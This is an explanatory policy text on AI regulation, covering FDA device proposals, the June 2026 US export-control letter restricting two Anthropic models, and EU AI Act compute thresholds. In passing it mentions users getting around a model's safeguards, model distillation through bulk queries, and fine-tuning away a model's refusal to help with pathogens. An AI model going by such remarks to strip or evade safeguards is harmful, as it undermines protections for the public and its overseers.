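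This is a sensible way to share information that developers won't disclose to every customer, and the FDA wouldn't have to review the same model repeatedly. But the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A company that earns most of its revenue from office workers and programmers may not want to show its training data to a medical regulator for a small group of customers. If enough device makers chose models whose developers have filed, that could push other developers to file too.

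### The responses so far

The FDA accepted comments until 19 October 2026 and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In its response, the Chamber supports the two-axis idea but opposes using the grid to assign devices to classes or review routes, which it says existing law already governs. It also wants the FDA to decide first whether each function is a device.

Doctors and hospitals are more concerned about who is responsible for errors. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the companies are best placed to evaluate their tools. The groups have an interest in avoiding liability, but their argument is fair, since a doctor can't realistically test a model for hidden faults. Their argument doesn't settle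 how to divide responsibility between the company that sells the device and the one that trained the model. The FDA's approach places nearly all of it on the device maker.

Lawyers disagree about whether the FDA could adopt these ideas under existing law. Lenz thinks the proposals for development and testing before sale fit current processes, but that monitoring after sale may need new authority. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says the approach as a whole would almost certainly require changes to the statute. Lenz is more persuasive about benchmarks, because the FDA could treat them as another kind of evidence. A general licence for a health assistant would be harder to fit under current law, which ties authorisation to an intended use.

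Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that Rick Abramson, who heads the FDA's digital health centre, has confirmed that the agency plans to issue formal guidance. Covington warns that this could take months or years. Congress may act in the meantime. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes a draft by Senator Bill Cassidy that would specify which AI health products fall under the FDA and which fall under the federal health IT office. It would also let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis, which would suit models that change every few months.

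## Deciding whether it is a controlled export

Medical device regulators start from what a maker intends its product to do, while export officials focus more on who will receive it and what the recipient could do with it. An assistant sold for office work can fall outside medical device law and still concern the US Commerce Department, because a foreign intelligence service could use it to break into computers.

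Many countries restrict exports of goods and knowledge that have both civilian and military uses. The US rules matter most for general-purpose AI because American companies make the best-known assistants and design most of the chips that run them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied those rules to access to an AI model for the first time.

### How US export control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls "dual-use" exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Each entry on the EAR's list of items has a classification number and a technical description, such as a chip above a certain speed, and indicates the destinations for which an exporter needs a licence. The exporter applies to BIS, which can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.

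The EAR also cover software and "technology", which here means information, such as the drawings for a machine. An engineer in California exports technology if she emails a controlled drawing to Shenzhen. She may also export it by showing the drawing to a Chinese colleague at the next desk. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The rule does not treat US permanent residents as foreign nationals.

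BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has used these confidential letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letters often come before a broader public rule.

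### The events of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that told several agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Under section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement for new models. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Trump had dropped an earlier plan for a 90-day review after the industry objected.

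A week later, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. It released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter on 12 June, after a report that users could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's main sentence, which required Anthropic to have an individual licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located". This included the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models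 from everyone, including Americans.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asking for his legal basis and his criteria for restoring access. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a California company whose software developers in Canada had lost access, asked a federal court to set the order aside, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*.

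Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter on 26 June, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and its own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that more than 100 institutions were approved. Fable 5 stayed under control until 30 June, when the department lifted the remaining restrictions. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, including giving the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards. Public access returned on 1 July, and Legion dropped its case within a week, according to Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026). No court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

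### The two grounds in the letter

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Lutnick relied on. The first lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. But the letter covered every foreign national in the world. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter also did not identify the military-intelligence use the models would serve.

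Lutnick could defend a worldwide rule as a precaution against diversion, because a Chinese agency could use an account opened in Canada, much as smugglers route chips through third countries. That reasoning works for anonymous customers but is weak for a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's office, because the company knows who she is. Lutnick's second letter exempted people in her position.

The other provision authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It contains no list of countries, so it suits a worldwide order better. The four House members asked in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) whether the department had first followed the Act's process for identifying such technologies, which involves other agencies and public notice. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee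 in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

Interim controls are meant to be imposed quickly, so Kessler's position has some logic. But if BIS can decide alone, in a confidential letter, that something is an emerging technology, the process Congress wrote has little effect.

### Whether a model is "technology"

The Act defines technology as information necessary for the "development, production or use" of another item, and the EAR use "required" instead of "necessary". For drawings of a jet engine, for example, the other item is the engine. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick's letter did not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary.

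This definition is hard to apply to general-purpose models. A model that can help with almost anything has some connection to a great many items on the list. But the EAR define "required" narrowly, covering only the portion of the technology that is peculiarly responsible for a controlled item's performance. Model weights that are also useful for many unrelated tasks hardly fit that description for any particular item.

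Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers separately whether the model's weights, its answers and access to the running model are controlled exports. He thinks the weights fit best, because they are the technology itself and BIS had already tried to list some model weights in 2025. But controlling them would not affect Fable 5's customers, because the weights never leave the servers. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign engineers, perhaps including some of those needed to repair the safeguards.

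A single answer may fit the definition better than the model does. Working code for attacking a certain kind of computer, for example, could be information required to develop a hacking tool that the EAR already control. The programmer who asked for code to take card payments on a shop's website received no such information. On this view, export control would depend on what the assistant wrote, as the line between legal information and legal advice does.

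*Harvard Law Review* replies that Lutnick's letter named the models but not particular answers or the controlled items those answers might help someone build. That is a good objection to the letter as written, but a narrower letter that specified both would have been much easier to defend.

### Whether an answer is a "release"

The deemed-export rule applies to a foreign national in the United States only if someone releases technology or source code to them. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. A person who types a question into Fable 5 does not see its weights or source code.

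In advisory opinions on cloud services from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had also told companies that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the bureau's website after the letter to Anthropic. A model can be an export if the company sends it out of the country, but users abroad who access it remotely also receive only its answers.

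The Commerce Department's best reply relies on distillation, or training a new model on another model's answers. With enough answers, a rival can copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights, and Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign developers of doing this. *Harvard Law Review* responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled programmer can work backwards from it to something like the source code.

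The comparison is persuasive for ordinary users, but less so for a laboratory that has actually extracted the model's abilities by sending it millions of questions and training a copy on the answers. Such cases would justify limits on bulk use or a ban on named companies, but not restrictions on someone who asks forty questions a month about tax returns, since that person isn't distilling the model.

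Congress's actions also count against the department. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled US technology. BIS had argued for the bill, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An agency may sensibly ask Congress to confirm a power it thinks it has, so BIS did not concede that it lacks the power, but exercising it is awkward when the bill has not become law.

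*Harvard Law Review* suggests that Anthropic could also have used an exception for software that is already widely disseminated. Fable 5 had been open to the public for three days, but nobody outside the company had a copy, so the exception helps only if using a model counts as receiving it. A lawyer could argue as a fallback that if access does transfer the model, Anthropic had already published it and the EAR no longer applied.

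### Answers that do not exist yet

An official can read a drawing before deciding whether to allow its export, but an AI assistant composes its answer only after the user asks. *Harvard Law Review* treats this as a further difficulty for the government, because a ban on answers that nobody has requested looks like a ban on potential access.

A general-purpose AI system composes its answer only when asked, but this hardly matters once a controlled answer has reached the user. The EAR expressly treat spoken exchanges as a way to release technology, and an engineer who answers a foreign colleague's question over lunch also composes her reply on the spot.

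It matters more for licensing. An employer applying for a license can describe what its engineer knows and which project her colleague will join, but Anthropic can't describe what information strangers will get from Fable 5 next month. BIS could license the model for a class of users, as it did with the annex of 26 June, or rely on the developer's safeguards to keep controlled information out of the model's answers.

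| What BIS might control | Is it "technology"? | Does an ordinary user receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Probably | No |
| An answer that helps build a controlled item | Plausibly, if BIS names the item | Yes |
| All use of the model | Doubtful, since most answers have no link to a controlled item | No, only individual answers |

Lutnick took the third course in his letter. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, called the legal framework "facially plausible" and saw one way to justify a ban on all foreign access: if the safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, the government might have to stop both. This is the most reasonable defence of the order, but it makes the legality of an export ban depend on how well a developer's safeguards work, and the EAR contain no standard for judging that.

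Using other statutes would not have been easier. The Treasury Department's sanctions against Russia already cover some cloud services, under a law that applies to "transactions" as well as exports. But that law exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

### The attempt to list model weights

The Biden administration had tried a more conventional method. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced closed models and new controls on chips, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The weights had their own classification entry, 4E091, which developers could read to work out in advance whether it covered their models. Anthropic could not do that in June 2026.

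The listing applied only to closed weights because the EAR generally do not cover published information. A developer would therefore have needed a licence to copy secret weights to a data centre abroad, but not to publish equally capable weights for anyone to download. This exemption follows from free-speech principles that are worth keeping, but it leaves a large gap if the aim is to deny an adversary dangerous abilities.

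In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, saying the rule would have stifled innovation. BIS removed the entry for model weights only in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), though many accounts, including *Harvard Law Review*'s, treat the rule as gone from May 2025. The unenforced entry was therefore still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but it would have been of little use to him because it did not cover API access.

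Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could still set a public standard by using 0Y521, a temporary category in the EAR for items that the control list does not yet cover. BIS could publish the technical characteristics that make a model a concern, and every developer could then check its own models against them.

### Controlling a service through its chips

A developer that runs its own model as a cloud service can cut off a customer immediately, which it can't do to someone who has downloaded the weights. Anthropic, for example, disabled both models within hours. The R Street Institute therefore goes too far when it argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint and that a cloud service has none. But it is right that access is hard to restrict by nationality, since people can disguise their location, and that nothing stops an American from forwarding an answer to a friend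 abroad.

Chips provide a physical chokepoint, which BIS used in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced US-designed chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries' data centres. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or any of 21 other countries under US arms embargoes.

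The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that adds up the speed of all the chips involved. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts this to 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Suppose a data centre in Japan has 10,000 H100s and rents 700 to a company based in Shanghai. Each H100 counts for 15,832 units, so the 700 total about 11.1 million, which is below the new limit. If the company rents another 100, the total rises to about 12.7 million and the data centre needs a licence, even though no chips have moved.

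BIS gets this result by treating a change from permitted to prohibited use as a new "transfer". Sellers also have to find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre can't or won't provide the information, BIS presumes the seller knew about the prohibited use. The rule doesn't cover chips in the United States because nobody has exported them, so the same Shanghai company could rent all 800 in Virginia without triggering it.

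The rule can also affect access to a finished model. According to Holland & Knight, BIS counts computing power that a company from another country uses to provide advanced models to a Chinese one. An American developer that runs its assistant in the Japanese data centre and sells API access to the Shanghai company could therefore bring the data centre under the rule. The limit is much harder to apply to an API customer, whose requests take up small slices of time on thousands of chips, than to a customer who rents whole servers.

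WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for all of this, since the bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. The rule still has a firmer basis than the letter to Anthropic, because advanced chips are listed items that leave the country and BIS has long restricted what buyers may do with exported goods. The rule is weakest where BIS now says that a 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company was the main user of a data centre's computing power. BIS asks companies that read the 2023 rule differently to report themselves.

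### Licensing without a statute

Critics on the left and the right have concluded that the government now licenses frontier models without a licensing law. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) makes this argument most fully. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it began a broad release only after the administration agreed in July. In early August, the administration reportedly completed the voluntary review framework but did not publish it. The R Street Institute describes the letter to Anthropic as the preclearance regime that the June order disclaimed.

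The order supports the charge of contradiction less well than these critics suppose. Section 3(c) provides only that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing. It does not forbid licensing under other laws, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already had. Lutnick's letter could therefore be consistent with the order and still go beyond what the export statute allows. HSF Kramer (2026) asks how voluntary a review can be when the government may respond to a refusal with export controls.

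The government says it acted reluctantly, for security reasons and within its existing powers. The White House described the controls as a last resort (CEPA, 2026), and a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic disputes this and says it received a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details. A Commerce Department spokesman told Semafor that officials had worked diligently to settle the matter in just two weeks.

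If the government's account is right, officials were not, as some suspected, punishing a company they were already facing in court. Other developers still can't tell from that account what would bring them a similar letter. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two standards the government might be using. The first would control a model only if it gives an adversary something not already available elsewhere. This would produce few controls, but officials would need to know what every rival model can do. The second would control any model with a dangerous ability, however common that ability is. It is easier to administer and could cover nearly every frontier model. Anthropic relied on the first standard when it argued that other public models could do the same things, but the government has not said which one it applies.

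"De facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened to Anthropic, which needed an actual licence for 18 days. It fits OpenAI less well, because the government made a request that OpenAI could in theory have refused, though OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. It is too early to say that the term describes a permanent system. The more serious complaint is the lack of published criteria, deadlines, written reasons and some form of appeal, which a normal licensing system has. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that it described as "transparent, fair, clear" in a statement quoted by Newsday (2026).

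Courts may not supply the missing standards soon. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most export decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging an agency, so a company that sued would mainly have to argue that BIS had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. After *Loper Bright*, judges would decide for themselves what the statute means. But a developer that needs its product back within days has good reason to negotiate rather than sue, as Anthropic did.

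By early December 2026, neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5 needed a licence under the June letter, and model weights no longer had an entry on the control list. The chip rule was in force, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. Congress had not passed the Remote Access Security Act or any of the broader bills on frontier AI. The events of June do not prevent BIS from sending another letter based on the same legal theory. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality, which could let it comply with another such letter by cutting off only foreign users.

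## Setting a legal threshold for general capability

When the US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models by letter in June 2026, other developers had no published test for whether their own models might be next. The EU's AI Act includes such a test. Since August 2025, the Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, regardless of how the models are used. The heaviest duties depend mainly on training compute, measured in arithmetic steps called floating-point operations (FLOP).

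Because the category covers general capability, applying it requires deciding how much capability is enough and how to measure it, but not what a model is for.

### From a definition to a number

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems. The definition applies regardless of how the provider brings the model to market, but it excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release.

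The definition contains no number. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it isn't feasible to list the tasks a model must be able to perform, so the Commission uses an indicative test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose that amount because training a model with a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on a large body of data typically takes about that much.

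The draft guidelines had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that its smallest reference models, which universities and research non-profits had trained, did not represent what the Act should cover.

The Commission recognizes that either part of the test can misclassify a model. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech passes both parts but isn't general-purpose, because it does only one job. A smaller model can qualify if it is exceptionally versatile. Compute is therefore only evidence of generality, so a provider whose model is just below the threshold can't rely on compute alone to show that the model isn't general-purpose.

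### The presumption of systemic risk

A second tier covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are those with high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the first threshold. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's online copy of the current text, shows that the July 2026 amendments kept this number.

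A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity long before a large training run, so the notice will often be due before training starts. In the same notice, the provider can use actual or forecast benchmark results to argue that its model is not among the most advanced. It can't argue that its safeguards have removed the risk, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to comply with the duties. The duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's argument.

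| Model | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| General-purpose | Keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content, and appoint an EU representative if based elsewhere |
| General-purpose, free and open-source | Adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary |
| Systemic risk, open-source or not | Everything in the first row, plus notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack |

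The Commission has been able to investigate and fine model providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that most large developers use a voluntary code of practice to show compliance, although Meta has not signed it.

### How to estimate training compute

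For most large language models, a provider can estimate compute with one multiplication:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token (a word or part of a word), training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the model. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the systemic-risk threshold.

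The formula treats size and data as interchangeable, so a smaller model can cross the first threshold when a larger one does not. One of the European Commission's reference models has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which puts its training compute at 7.5 × 10^22, below the threshold. Another has 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which puts it above the threshold at 1.3 × 10^23.

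A provider can also estimate its training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% with either method. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith could have used 10.4 × 10^24 and passed the second threshold, 10^25, without knowing it.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

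The Commission also uses compute to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one. In principle, this happens if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses one third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other. A modifier that becomes a provider has duties on documentation, copyright and training content only for the modification. If the original carried systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the duties in the table's last row.

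Suppose the insurance broker with 60 staff fine-tunes Llama 3.1 on 100 million tokens of customer correspondence. That takes about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one fifty-thousandth of the compute that would make the broker a model provider, so it won't have to document Meta's training data. It may still become the provider of a high-risk *system* if it uses the fine-tuned model to screen job applicants.

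This is a sensible result for the broker, but the same rule applies to people who want to make a model more dangerous. Fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Someone could download a model's weights and train away its refusal to help with pathogens using far less than a third of the original compute, which would greatly change the systemic risk. The one-third threshold is only indicative, so the European Commission could still treat that person as a provider. This is less likely, though, because the Commission has written in its published answers to common questions that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third.

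### Why legislators chose compute

Systemic risk depends on capability, and AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* describes compute as only one of the relevant approximations for capability. Compute has practical advantages over the alternatives. Developers can calculate it from records they already keep, and they can estimate it before the model exists. A capability test can't start until there is a model to test, and by then employees may be using the model or someone may have stolen it.

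Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who ran workshops on the subject in 2023, said that a high compute threshold automatically exempts small developers, who can't afford such large training runs. They also thought that new abilities would probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. But they warned that strict duties would give developers a reason to count their compute in ways that keep the total below the threshold. Some US bank customers similarly split large sums into smaller ones because banks must report cash transactions above $10,000.

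### SB 1047 and the release of o1

US policymakers also used compute as a threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In California, SB 1047 would have applied to models whose training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. Because of the cost condition, a model trained with a given amount of compute could have fallen outside the law as computing became cheaper. Developers of covered models would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire outside auditors.

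Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

On 12 September, seventeen days before the veto, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI reported that its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. o1's score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and to 93% when a scoring program picked the best of 1,000 attempts.

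The rise from 12% to 74% came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. OpenAI then raised the score from 74% to 93% by using more computation on each question, without training o1 further. No compute threshold has counted this additional computation.

### What the count includes

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong. Early rules focused on pre-training, the first stage of training and then by far the largest, but reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use have since become more important. The criticism about reinforcement learning applies less to the AI Act than to a rule that counts only pre-training, because the Commission counts all computation that directly changes a model's parameters. However, the Commission counts every operation equally,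 although an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add more reasoning ability than one spent on pre-training.

*Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds that none bases a duty on the computation a system uses when it runs. Counting that computation toward a threshold would be difficult because the customer often decides how much to buy. A company that pays for 1,000 attempts at a problem has a stronger system than one that pays for a single attempt, and the provider can't know before release which customers it will have.

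Even within training, the Commission has had to draw some fine distinctions.

| Computation | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data (training text written by a model), including text the developer throws away | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training another model whose weights the developer reuses | Yes |
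| Training a larger "teacher" model whose answers the new model learns to imitate | No |
| Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something | No |
| Safety tests | No |

Most of these choices are defensible individually. Counting reused weights stops a developer from resetting the total by starting from an existing model, and excluding safety tests avoids discouraging them. Excluding the compute used to train a teacher model is harder to justify. A developer could train a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and distil it into a model that needs 10^24. Of the teacher's compute, only the part used to generate training answers would count towards the smaller model's total, which could stay well below the threshold even if the smaller model kept most of the teacher's ability.

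Models that keep learning after release are also difficult to classify. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of pre-training as part of one lifecycle, and expects the provider to keep a running total of the compute used. A model released at 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations would cross the threshold after a few large updates. But Recital 111 refers to activities that enhance a model "prior to deployment", so a provider could argue that learning from live users doesn't count. No court has considered the question.

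### How well compute tracks capability

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It separates the effect of compute from the effects of release date and developer.

Compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier but only 32% of the variation across all 809 models. Developers also got inconsistent results from their own methods. After allowing for release date and developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times more efficient at turning compute into test scores than models at the 10th.

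The frontier result is uncertain because it depends on GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has not published. Mertens and colleagues decomposed the scores of the best model in each of two periods, Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, using an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates 6.4 × 10^25, about sixty times lower. With Epoch's figure and the same fitted slope, extra compute would account for roughly three fifths of the improvement between the two models, instead of all of it. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the proprietary models whose compute figures came from the same outside source, scale remained the main driver at the frontier. They also left out reasoning models such as o1, because they had no data on how much compute these models use when they run.

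Newer evidence suggests that training compute has become a weaker guide to capability. According to Globaia, METR examined progress inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 and found that models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI that helps researchers and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. The estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. If the estimate is roughly right, a regulator who tracked only compute would have missed the acceleration.

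Training compute still seems a reasonable way to find candidates for the top tier, where developers combine good methods with enormous training runs. It is a poor guide to which of two mid-sized models is more capable. This is a problem for the 10^25 FLOP threshold, because the largest training runs now far exceed it and models near the threshold are only mid-sized.

### A fixed line and a moving frontier

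Training GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and few other models came close in 2023. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) forecasts that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. If that happens, the Commission would spend much of its time on models that are far from the most advanced, or on their providers' requests to leave the tier.

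Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell fifty-fold in little more than two years, or about sevenfold a year. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests a much faster fall. A commenter there replies that a few large, inefficient models, including Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, drive the result, because almost any later model looks efficient by comparison.

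If training efficiency improves sevenfold a year, a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model one year later with about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If it improves sixtyfold, the developer would need only 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, barely enough for the new model to count as general-purpose under the law.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who concludes from such trends that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism has less force against the Act's 10^25 threshold, because the Act requires the Commission to amend it when technology makes that necessary, and to supplement it with benchmarks.

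More efficient training is a reason for the Commission to lower the threshold, because smaller models become capable of more. The growing number of models above the threshold is a reason to raise it. The right direction depends on whether the aim is to regulate the newest models or the dangerous ones, a choice that Toner and Fist identified in 2023. The Act mostly regulates the newest, since it compares a model with the most advanced ones, and the Commission says that the required level will rise over time. This approach suits risks nobody has seen before, but it suits weapons assistance much less well, because a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen is no safer once better models exist.

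### Measured capability as the trigger

A law could test what models can do instead of relying on a proxy. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes to define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This standard rises as the best models improve, and it covers capable models regardless of size. Because the definition includes systems, an evaluator could also test a model with its tools and with ample computation for each question.

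Such a definition needs a common scale, since developers rarely test their models on all the same benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method that combines overlapping results into a single score without assuming anything about compute. The method works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

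That is high enough to speak of general capability, but a model could still be ordinary overall and outstanding at finding security holes. Developers' safety policies therefore tend to set separate thresholds for particular dangers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define capabilities that call for stronger security and limits on release. A statute could do the same, using a general score to identify the newest models and fixed tests for dangers that remain after more capable models appear.

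Outsiders can also assess capability more easily than compute. Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of many models whose developers kept their training details secret. On models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and Epoch AI did not try the method on reasoning models. A regulator that doubts a provider's compute figure may have to estimate compute from benchmark scores too, in which case it might as well use the scores directly.

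### Who tests, and the reward for not looking

The developer can test earliest and has the best access, but it also benefits from a low score. It can lower the score by giving the model few attempts, basic tools and plain instructions, and still report the result accurately. Better instructions may reveal more ability months after release, without any change to the weights.

A trigger that depends on test results also rewards developers for not testing. Suppose two companies each train a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The first runs thorough tests and finds that its model matches the best in the world. Under Article 51, the model has high-impact capabilities, and the company must meet the upper tier's duties. The second company has an equally good model but runs no tests, so a regulator has no test results to use against it. The current rules make this worse because a provider has to notify the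 Commission only when it crosses a compute threshold. The Commission could add benchmarks that also require notice, but it would then have to make developers run them.

Government testers or independent evaluators would reduce the problem. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself, and a panel of scientists can alert it to models that deserve attention. But in its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission described outside evaluation as a developing field whose methods might be inconsistent at first. A threshold needs consistent methods more than most rules do, because companies just above and just below it will have very different costs.

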